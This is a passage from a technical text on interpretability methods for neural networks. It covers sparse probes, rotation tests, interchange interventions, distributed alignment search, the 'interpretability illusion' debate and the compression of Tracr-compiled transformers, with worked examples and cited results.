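Sparse probes and kurtosis both examine the weights that read a variable, but dedication depends on the directions along which the network stores it. These weights and directions differ when the storage directions of two variables overlap. In the earlier example, a is stored along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), so the stream is (a + b, b). A probe for a has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which makes a look spread out although the network stores it only in the first. The probe for b needs only the second coordinate, so b seems to have its own coordinate even though it is also stored in the first, which a uses.

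In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned that a classifier trained on brain recordings can put large weights on a channel that contains no signal of interest, because that channel helps cancel noise in another.

The difference between averages is closer to the storage direction. If a and b vary independently, the average vector when a = 1 minus the average vector when a = 0 is (1, 0) in this example, and the same difference for b is (1, 1). Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used such differences to rank the 768 coordinates of a multilingual language model by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as gender and number. They compared this ranking with two others derived from probes, across 156 combinations of language, attribute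 and layer.

In about half of the combinations, one type of probe could do better with random or deliberately bad coordinates than the other type did with its own top-ranked ones. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of coordinates. Ranking by average differences wasn't the best method for probing, but the coordinates it selected affected the model's predictions more than those selected by the two probe-based rankings. This method does have the scale problem, because a coordinate with large values tends to show large differences.

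### Matching a variable to one coordinate

The most direct test asks how well any single coordinate tracks the variable. On training inputs, one picks the coordinate with the strongest correlation, positive or negative:

i* = argmaxᵢ |corr(xᵢ, v)|

The score is the correlation between that coordinate and v on held-out inputs, with the sign flipped if the training correlation was negative. We use held-out inputs because the best of many coordinates will correlate with v on the training inputs by chance. With 1,000 coordinates of pure noise and 100 training inputs, the strongest correlation is typically about 0.3.

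Correlations among the variables distort this score. When two random digits are added, the carry has a correlation of 0.58 with the first digit, because larger digits make a carry more likely. A coordinate that holds only the first digit would score 0.58 as a match for the carry. Choosing inputs on which the carry and the first digit are uncorrelated removes this false match. Unequal scales don't distort the score in the native basis, because rescaling a coordinate doesn't affect its correlations.

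How the test encodes the variable also matters. If a model gives a digit its own ten coordinates in a one-hot code, the correlation between the digit's numerical value and the best of those coordinates is only 0.52. To detect the code, the test has to treat each value as a separate yes-or-no variable, such as "the digit is 7".

A high score doesn't show that the coordinate belongs to one variable, since several variables can match the same coordinate. Requiring a different coordinate for each variable prevents this, but a wide stream still has an advantage because it offers more candidates. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two three-unit networks whose units are uncorrelated with each other. Their similarity score is 0, but each scores a perfect 1 against a third network with six units. Comparing a stream with rotated copies of itself removes the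 advantage of width because every copy has the same number of coordinates.

### The rotation test

A rotation test computes any of these coordinate-level scores in three kinds of basis.

1. Compute the score in the native basis, for example the average best-match correlation over all the program's variables.
2. Draw a random rotation Q, replace every recorded vector x by Qx, and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of coordinates. Average the results over several rotations.
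3. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, and evaluate it on held-out inputs.

Random rotations show what score to expect if the axes had no special meaning. One can draw them uniformly by applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure to the columns of a matrix of normally distributed numbers. To find the best rotation Q, de Varda and colleagues write it as the matrix exponential of a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so gradient descent can adjust its free entries without further constraints, starting from S = 0, which gives the native basis. For a 384-dimensional stream, S has 73,536 free entries, so the search can easily overfit. They choose the stopping point on a validation set and compute the final score on a separate test set.

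If each variable has its own coordinate, the native score should equal the best score and be far above the random one. With 384 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, a random rotation would lower the best-match correlation of a variable that matches one coordinate perfectly from 1 to about 0.16. If each variable has its own one-dimensional subspace at an arbitrary angle, the native score should be no better than the random score, while the best score is still 1. For the overlapping layout (a + b, b), no rotation gives both variables a score of 1, because the directions that read them exactly, (1, −1) and (0, 1), aren't orthogonal.

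The contrast is much weaker in small spaces. In two dimensions, a random rotation gives an average best-match score of 0.90. The plain layout scores 1, and the 45-degree layout scores 0.71, the lowest possible score.

The search should use one rotation for all the variables. If each variable had its own rotation, the search could align one axis with that variable's probe direction, and the score would not show whether the variables fit into orthogonal dimensions together.

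Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran an early rotation test in *Network Dissection*, on a 256-unit layer of an image-recognition network. They counted the distinct visual concepts that individual units detected. Randomly rotating the layer's axes reduced this count by 80% without losing any information. With partial rotations, the count fell as the angle grew.

In a variant of the rotation test, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the MLP neuron activations of language models by a random matrix instead of a rotation. Single neurons detected compound words such as "social security" better than the random mixtures did. But each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, which favors aligning features with neurons, and the researchers expected no such alignment in the residual stream.

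Unequal scales can make a rotation test misleading even when the score is a correlation. Suppose a and b have the 45-degree layout and a third coordinate holds an unrelated value that varies 100 times as much. The native score for a is still 0.71. After a random rotation of all three coordinates, the unrelated value usually dominates every coordinate, and the score falls close to 0. The native basis looks privileged even though neither a nor b has its own coordinate. The best rotation scores 1, which shows that a and b are not aligned with the native coordinates.

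Standardizing the coordinates before rotating them would remove the imbalance, but it also changes the angles between directions, so variables with orthogonal subspaces may no longer look orthogonal. Individual tokens can cause a similar problem. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens often had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest and inflated the results.

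### Readable variables that the output does not use

These methods find where a variable can be read, but later layers may not read it there. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, two coordinates hold identical values after the first MLP, but the output depends on only one of them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) found a similar problem in a trained transformer whose task has an obvious step-by-step solution.

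The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The formula is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the answer is 15 for D = 0, 15 for D = 1 and 0 for D = 2. The formula suggests four variables: the power B^D, the quotient N/B^D, the rounded-down quotient and the answer.

Darade and Thorat trained three copies of a ten-layer transformer from different random starting points. The residual stream had 384 dimensions, and each layer had 12 attention heads and an MLP with 1,536 hidden neurons. N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B not seen in training.

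Linear probes, fitted and tested on separate parts of the held-out data, decoded all four variables:

| Variable | Where the probe worked best | R² from the stream | R² from raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's digit, after the first layer | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | D's digit, after the third layer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | D's digit, after the third layer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Position that predicts the second answer digit, after the last layer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

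The raw-input control shows that the probes weren't just combining N, B and D linearly. The untrained control was less reassuring, because probes could decode the intermediate variables quite well even before training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained R² and 1 for B^D after the first layer, and 89% for the answer after the last. For the two quotients at D's digit, it closed at most about 33% of the gap on average, so where the trained models reached an R² of 0.96, the untrained ones must already have been at roughly 0.94.

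The researchers then tested what the answer depended on. Since D comes last in the prompt, the vectors at D's digit can affect the answer only through attention from the output positions. Blocking that attention in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. Accuracy fell to 73% when only the first two layers were blocked, but stayed at 99.75% when the last six were. The output positions therefore relied mostly on information they took from D's digit in early layers, although the quotients remained decodable in later layers.

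Next, they replaced what attention carried from D's digit to the output positions with what it carried on a different input. This is closely related to an interchange intervention, which swaps part of the activations between two inputs. If the output positions read a quotient from D's digit, taking that information from an input with a different N should change the answer. It never did, even though the two inputs always had different answers and therefore different rounded-down quotients. Taking the information from an input with a different B never changed the answer either. When the other input differed only in D, the models gave that input's answer 99.84% of the time.

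A search for the attention connections that the models needed gave consistent results. Keeping about a fifth of the connections preserved 93% accuracy, and these carried N, B and D to the output positions along mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotients may appear at D's digit because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so computations that are useful at the output positions could leave related values elsewhere.

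They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the models may still compute a quotient there. But a sparse probe or a rotation test could have found a neat set of coordinates for the quotient at D's digit, even though the answer does not depend on the quotient stored there.

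## Finding which dimensions affect the output: swaps, masks and learned subspaces

A probe can't establish whether later layers use a value, as the quotients at D's digit showed. To find out which dimensions matter, researchers change the activations and observe the output. If a variable occupies certain dimensions, replacing their values with those from another input should affect the output in the same way as making that change to the variable in the program.

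### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the model on both and record the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position. They then run the base again, replace part of its vector with the same part of the source's vector, and run the remaining layers.

The prediction comes from running the program on the base with one variable set to its value on the source. Suppose the task is to add two-digit numbers, and the variable is the carry from the ones to the tens. The base, 23 + 45, has no carry, and the source, 17 + 26, has one. With the source's carry, the program outputs 78 instead of 68. If the swapped part holds the carry and nothing else that affects the output, the model should also output 78. An output of 68 would mean the swap had no effect, and 43 would mean it replaced the whole problem.

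Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the program's. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use it as a graded score in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because they consider a perfect match unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks.

The score depends on the choice of pairs. Two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so a random base and source have the same carry in 50.5% of pairs. A swap that did nothing would therefore have an IIA of 50.5%. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) avoids this problem in some of its tests by reporting two scores. Sensitivity covers pairs in which the swap should change the variable, and invariance covers pairs in which it should not. A swap that did nothing would score 0% on sensitivity and 100% on invariance.

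### Masks and subspaces

The simplest swap replaces some coordinates and leaves the rest alone. With a mask m that has one entry per coordinate, the new vector is

h′ = h_base + m ∗ (h_source − h_base)

where ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Where mᵢ is 1, the coordinate takes the source's value, and where mᵢ is 0, it keeps the base's.

Masks work badly when each variable has its own subspace but not its own coordinates. The earlier 45-degree layout, ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), is an example. The base has a = 0 and b = 0, and the aim is to change a to 1 without changing b. The table shows the values of a and b decoded from the resulting vector for two sources.

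| Part swapped | Source a = 1, b = 0 | Source a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | a = 0.5, b = −0.5 | a = 0, b = 0 |
| Second coordinate | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 1, b = 1 |
| Both coordinates | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |

No mask works for both sources. Swapping both coordinates looks correct with the first source, but only because b is 0 on both inputs, so a good test also needs pairs in which the other variables differ.

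The last row swaps a direction instead of a coordinate. For k directions, let U be a matrix whose k columns are orthogonal unit vectors. The swap is then

h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Uᵀ measures how far the two vectors differ along each direction, and U turns those differences back into a vector. Everything orthogonal to the k directions stays as it was in the base. If the columns of U are coordinate axes, UUᵀ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each chosen coordinate and 0 elsewhere, which is a mask.

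Every mask of k coordinates selects a k-dimensional subspace, so the best subspace of a given size can't do worse than the best mask of that size. To test whether a variable has its own coordinates, one can find the smallest mask and the smallest subspace that reach the same IIA. The two sizes should match if it does, and the mask should need to be larger if the variable has only its own subspace.

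A small mask alone is weak evidence that a variable has its own coordinates. Suppose a 384-dimensional stream stores a binary variable along one randomly oriented direction, and later layers treat any reading above 1/2 as a 1. The 48 or so largest entries of such a direction typically make up half of its squared length, so swapping just those coordinates moves the reading about halfway, enough to flip the variable. The same swap moves the reading of another variable, stored along an unrelated direction, by only about an eighth. A mask covering an eighth of the stream could therefore approach 100% IIA for a variable that has no coordinates of its own and occupies a one-dimensional subspace.

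A 384-dimensional stream has 2³⁸⁴ possible masks, too many to try. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) lets each entry of the mask m take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts the entries by gradient descent until the model's outputs match the program's, and then rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

### How DAS finds a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, finds U by gradient descent.

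1. Researchers choose a layer, a token position and a size k for each variable.
2. They draw pairs of inputs and use the program to compute the correct output after each swap.
3. They rotate the base and source vectors with a matrix R, swap the first k entries for one variable and the next k for another, rotate the result back, and finish the run.
4. They adjust R to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's output and the program's. The model's own weights stay frozen.

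The first k rows of R form the columns of U for the first variable. As in the rotation test, all the variables should share one R, which makes their subspaces orthogonal by construction. A high IIA then shows that orthogonal subspaces are enough to control the variables.

A two-unit network from the same paper shows that the result of a swap depends on the choice of axes. The network computes "x₁ and x₂" by rotating the inputs by 20 degrees, adding the two hidden values and subtracting 1.8, with a positive result meaning true. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping x₁ should make the output true under the program. Swapping the first hidden unit gives −0.26, which is false, but rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap gives 0.08, as the program requires.

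The paper's main experiment used a small ReLU network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and outputs whether (w = x) and (y = z) have the same truth value. These two equalities are the program's variables. In the 16-unit first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 1.00 with eight, though with eight the two subspaces fill the layer. Searching over groups of neighboring units gave at best 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole units gave 0.73. These scores come from the pairs used to fit the rotation, so they don't measure generalization.

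A subspace can reach perfect IIA even if it stores only the information needed to compute the variable. In a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found 256 of 768 dimensions that behaved like the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". A second rotation inside that subspace split it into two parts that acted as the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Later layers could compute the relation from these identities. In the equality network, the same test reached an IIA of only 0.51, which suggests that this network stored the equality itself.

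### Choosing the size and the place

DAS needs a new run for every k, and a stream with 1,024 dimensions offers 1,024 choices. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which adjusts the size during training. Each variable takes the rotated dimensions between two movable boundaries, b_low and b_high. Dimension i takes a share Mᵢ of its value from the source and the rest from the base:

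Mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b_low)/β) · sigmoid((b_high − i)/β)

The temperature β starts high, which makes the boundaries soft, and falls during training. If the upper boundary is at 3.5, the second factor is 0.62 for dimension 3 and 0.38 for dimension 4 when β is 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 when β is 0.1. Before the final evaluation, every share becomes exactly 0 or 1. The published objective is cross-entropy with no penalty for width, so the resulting size works but is not necessarily the smallest that would.

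Wu and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, using the task of judging whether a price lies between two bounds. They compared four possible programs. Two have yes-or-no variables for whether the price satisfies a bound, and both reached an IIA at or above the model's own accuracy of 0.85. The other two, based on the midpoint of the range and on the range as a whole, peaked at about 0.72. A random rotation already gave about 0.50 for the first two programs and 0.60 for the other two, so the 0.72 peak was only about 0.12 above its random baseline.

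Choosing the layer and position also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate needs its own DAS run. PLOT, by Chang and colleagues, narrows the candidates without gradient descent. It swaps each variable in the program on many input pairs and records how the output changes. It then does the same for each candidate site in the network, which can be a whole layer, a block of coordinates or a single neuron. If a site holds the carry, swapping it should change the output on the same pairs, and in the same way, as swapping the carry in the program.

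Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, then distributes each variable's weight over the sites with the most similar effects. A variant can leave irrelevant sites almost unmatched. The procedure can start with whole layers, keep the best one for each variable, and repeat the matching on smaller parts of it. The result can be used directly as a swap or to choose where DAS searches. With this guidance, DAS on the language model Gemma-2-2B took about 25 minutes instead of 510, with slightly lower accuracy.

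The poor result for single units in the equality task may reflect a narrow search. That search covered only neighboring units in one layer, whereas PLOT could combine any of the 48 units in a similar network with three layers of 16. Using individual neurons, PLOT reached an IIA of 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS. But PLOT's swaps are also more flexible than masks. They weight the chosen sites and multiply the whole change by up to 16, so a unit can move well past its value on the source input. High accuracy with such a swap therefore doesn't establish that a variable has its own coordinates.

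Chang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which isn't a transformer, to add two 4-bit numbers, and looked for the three internal carries in its 16-dimensional state. They compared the state's native coordinates with directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation.

| Method | Mean IIA over five runs | Dimensions used for the three carries in one run |
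|---|---|---|
| PLOT, native coordinates | 0.792 | 8, 16, 8 |
| PLOT, PCA directions | 0.936 | 1, 2, 1 |
| DAS guided by PLOT | 0.991 | 2, 8, 4 |

For the second carry, the native version swapped the entire state, while PLOT's best PCA swap used only two directions. This is what we would expect if carries lie along mixtures of coordinates. However, the swap sizes are only rough evidence, because the selection maximized accuracy rather than minimizing swap size at a fixed accuracy.

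### Swaps that work through dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Its example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The component h₁ is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is dormant because it is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

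Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Their hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4). Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden vector, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Swapping h₃ gives the same output, but here h₃ hasn't changed. The swap used the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which changed the output.

MLP layers have plenty of room for this effect. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's 3,072 hidden neurons feed into a 768-dimensional stream, so the output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues proposed removing the part of a learned direction that lies in those dimensions and swapping along the rest. If the swap then loses most of its effect, they suspect an illusion.

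The test used sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the menu to", which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. The variable is the position of the repeated name. The test compared a DAS direction in the layer-8 MLP with one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model switched to the wrong name, as the program predicts. Reductions above 100% mean the average preference reversed.

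| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that later weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping along the MLP direction had a sizable effect, even though swapping the whole layer did not change the output in the intended way. Most of that effect vanished in the test, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. One likely reason is that many later layers read from it, and together they leave fewer directions unread than a single MLP output matrix does.

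Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that the test also rejects directions nobody would call illusory. In the toy network, h₃ is the direction (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that shorter vector in the swap formula raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

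But that figure depends on the vector's length. Swapping along a one-dimensional subspace requires a unit vector, and after rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so both candidates reduce to that direction and the rescaled test can't separate them. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

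In their reply, Wu and colleagues argued more broadly that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful description of a representation may include some of them. They also objected to the language-model evidence. They reproduced an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and read the 4% as a failure to find the variable at all. They criticized the log-odds measure because the preference can drop by about half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

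In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's group fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The reply objects that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so finding one is not evidence of an interesting variable.

The two groups largely agree about the residual stream, where one direction controls the position variable in most cases. In the toy network, h₃ is a single coordinate with perfect IIA, but DAS could instead return (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has the same size and IIA. An oblique direction from DAS therefore doesn't show that a variable lacks its own coordinate. Checking this also requires fitting a mask and comparing its size with that of the DAS subspace.

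### Non-linear maps can fit almost anything

Masks and DAS assume that a variable lies in a linear subspace. A more general swap passes the base and source vectors through an invertible function φ, exchanges some of the resulting entries, and applies the inverse of φ. The swap is a mask if φ leaves the vector unchanged, and DAS if φ is a rotation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, the test can't distinguish between programs that solve the task. Under five assumptions, each such program has some φ that gives perfect IIA.

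- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The program's variables can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, if every input has its own vector, φ can work like a lookup table. The swapped entries can identify the source, and the remaining entries can identify the base. The inverse of φ can then map each combination to a vector that yields the program's answer, even if the network doesn't compute the variable.

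A smaller example shows how a flexible φ can make a layer appear to hold a variable that only later layers compute. Suppose the earlier stream holds two bits, p and q, and later layers output p and c, where c is 1 if the bits differ. An invertible function can relabel the four states from (p, q) to (p, c). Swapping c from source (1, 0) into base (0, 0) then gives p = 0 and c = 1, which the inverse turns into p = 0 and q = 1. The output is right for this and every other pair, which no linear swap can achieve, even though the layer holds only p and q.

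Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such functions. They used reversible residual networks, which have an exact inverse, as φ. On the equality task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, but non-linear maps had near-perfect IIA in all three layers. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network. Masks, built by adding one neuron at a time to reduce the loss, generally did worst.

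The same happened in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on a task like the one with the repeated name. Non-linear maps achieved perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map achieved almost perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps approached perfect IIA only late in training and followed the model's performance more closely.

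This pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this formally. A linear map also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. They advise restricting φ to linear maps if there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against the complexity of φ, with no principled way to choose the balance.

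The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists but doesn't guarantee that it will work on new data. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the non-linear map failed to generalize. The theorem does little to weaken claims that a variable has its own coordinates or its own subspace, since those claims are about linear storage. It matters more for variables that no linear subspace isolates. If DAS fails and a non-linear map succeeds, the model might encode the variable non-linearly, or the map might have learned to compute it.

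### Activations that no input produces

Even a linear swap can create a vector that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. They also prove that making every possible coordinate swap produces some vectors outside the region of natural activations, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

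Variables with their own coordinates can form such a box if all combinations of their values occur. When correlations between the variables rule out some combinations, the box is missing corners. A swap can then create a combination that no input has, even though each variable has its own coordinates.

Grant and colleagues found that Boundless DAS and two other common kinds of intervention all shifted activations away from their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless, for example if it lies along directions that later weights map to zero, or if later layers depend only on a value's sign and not its size. In the toy network with hidden vector (x, 0, x), swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and swapping along the dormant direction gives (3, 2, 1). Neither vector can occur naturally, so we can't tell a good swap from a misleading one just by checking whether it leaves the distribution.

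The harmful cases activate parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. In one example from the paper, three ReLU neurons take a four-dimensional vector as input, and a positive total means class A. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Adding the difference between the class averages to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. But the entire positive total comes from the third neuron, which is off for all four natural states. The edit therefore has the expected effect without using the mechanism that normally identifies class A.

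An edit can also look harmless in the tested contexts but change the answer in others. With one more layer and a context signal added, the same edited state leads to class A when the signal is weak. With stronger signals it leads to a third class, C, even though those signals would not produce C on their own.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which every variable already has the value that the swap should produce. The average of these is the target h_target. The loss penalizes swapped vectors that are far from it or point in a different direction:

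L = ½‖h′ − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_target)

On the Alpaca price task, adding this loss with a small weight moved the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic test with ten classes, a version of the loss restricted to the variables' own subspaces replaced the usual DAS loss. This reduced the distance between the natural and swapped distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised IIA from 0.997 to 0.999. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

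The remedy needs natural examples of each target combination, so it can't provide a target for combinations that never occur. A smaller distance also doesn't rule out hidden routes. Grant and colleagues describe the remedy as a first step and have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

### Controls for a localization claim

Swaps provide stronger evidence than probes, but only about the edits and inputs that researchers test. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that such evidence supports the claim that an edit changes behavior under the tested conditions, but doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism or that the effect will extend to new kinds of input.

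Testing on held-out inputs matters even more here than for probes, because the search fits far more parameters. The rotation matrix for Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional stream has 16.8 million entries. Chang and colleagues use one set of pairs to find candidate sites, another to choose settings and a third for the final score. The failure on unseen names showed that new pairs may not be enough if they reuse old values, so the test set should also contain new names, numbers or objects.

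A random network is again a useful baseline. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with 16-dimensional inputs. It couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. This baseline is therefore needed for a wide residual stream, even with a linear map. Another useful check is to run the same search where the variable can't yet be present, as Wu and colleagues did in Alpaca at the token just before the price.

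The swap should not change other variables. In the addition example, the answer 78 partly tests this, because it requires the ones digit to stay at 8. Input pairs that differ in many variables at once make the test stricter. Scoring sensitivity and invariance separately shows whether a good average hides a failure in either one.

An average score can also hide a mistake about which variable the subspace holds. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. To see where it failed, they grouped inputs that could swap activations successfully. The largest group was mostly inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was the same as o₃. The location tracked only o₃. If each of the three statements is true half the time, a location that holds only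 o₃ would score about 0.81 when tested as the answer, close to the observed 0.78.

A localization claim has to include the size of the subspace. Adding directions that later layers don't use doesn't change the output, so a large subspace can have the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a small one inside it. If the output depends on a single variable, swapping the whole vector can give perfect IIA. Testing several sizes, from one dimension up to the full stream, shows how many dimensions the variable needs.

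Testing whether a variable has its own coordinates requires the same curve for masks, both in the native basis and in randomly rotated copies of the stream. If the variable does, it should need a far smaller mask in the native basis than in the rotated copies.

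## What happens when compiled models are compressed or retrained

The compiler assigns each program variable its own dimensions in a compiled model's residual stream. To test whether training would keep this layout, researchers can start from a compiled program and let gradient descent change how the model stores the variables. They have compressed compiled models into narrower residual streams, trained new transformers to follow the same programs, and taught a pretrained language model to reproduce a compiled model's residual stream.

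### Compressing a Tracr model

Lindner and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2023, on two models compiled with Tracr. They placed one trainable matrix W between the layers and the residual stream and froze every other weight. We can write W as a d × D matrix, where D is the number of coordinates in the compiled stream and d is the number in the compressed stream. Column j is the direction in the compressed stream that stores what coordinate j used to hold.

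When a layer writes a vector y, the model adds Wy to the compressed stream. When a layer reads the stream z, it receives Wᵀz. If x is the sum of everything written so far, in the compiled model's coordinates, then z = Wx and the layer receives

Wᵀz = WᵀWx

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j. It measures how much of coordinate j appears in the value read for coordinate i. If WᵀW were the identity matrix, every layer would receive exactly what it received before compression. That is impossible when d is smaller than D, so some coordinates must overlap or disappear.

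Training minimizes the average over inputs of

L_out + L_layer, where L_layer = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²

L_out compares the final outputs of the compressed and compiled models, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. In L_layer, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ is the same layer's output in the compressed model. This term trains W to preserve the program's intermediate results as well as its answers. The two terms had equal weight, though other weightings gave similar results.

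### What survives in `frac_prevs`

Lindner and colleagues shrank the residual stream of the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to six without hurting performance. They examined WᵀW for an eight-dimensional stream to see what the compression had kept.

| Coordinates | Role in the program | After compression to eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | Output | Mostly separate |
| `is_x` | Value that attention averages | Mostly separate, but shares some space with `tokens:x` |
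| `tokens:x` | Input from which the MLP computes `is_x` | Mostly separate, but shares some space with `is_x` |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | None | Dropped |
| Position code | Tells attention which tokens came earlier | Overlapping directions |

The learned matrix kept the task variables and discarded the unused tokens. Principal component analysis preserved different information when it reduced the same stream to eight dimensions, because it keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not the program uses them.

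The overlaps are less damaging than they may look because only one position is on at a time, so position codes can share dimensions as sparse features do in toy models. They are also between values of one variable rather than between different variables.

The directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x` overlap, but the two variables hold nearly the same information, so the overlap need not cause errors. Suppose the direction for `tokens:x` has length 1, the direction for `is_x` has length 0.8, and their dot product is 0.36, which puts them 63 degrees apart. The first MLP reads `tokens:x` before anything has written `is_x`, so it gets the correct value, 1, at every "x". After the MLP has written `is_x`, the attention head reads it at the same tokens and gets 0.36 from `tokens:x` plus 0.8² = 0.64 from `is_x`, which also adds up to the correct value, 1.

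This result supports separate directions for the main task variables, but not separate coordinates. If Q is any rotation of the compressed stream, replacing W by QW gives

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW

A matrix that puts `frac_prevs` in one compressed coordinate therefore produces the same plot as a matrix that spreads it over all eight. Both also have the same loss, because the layers receive the same inputs, so the objective doesn't favor either. But Lindner and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts each entry of W separately and so could still favor some axes. Detecting that would require looking at W itself or comparing it with rotated copies.

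The experiment also limits what gradient descent can change. The layers are frozen, so they still compute every variable in the program, and L_layer is lower when W preserves those variables. Because every layer uses the same W, each variable keeps one direction throughout the network. Lindner and colleagues mention separate matrices for different layers as an alternative, which would allow more realistic layouts but make it harder to preserve the original computation. Their result shows how gradient descent packs a given set of variables into a narrow stream, which is an easier question than whether a model would learn those variables in the first place.

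### Correct sorting with a different code

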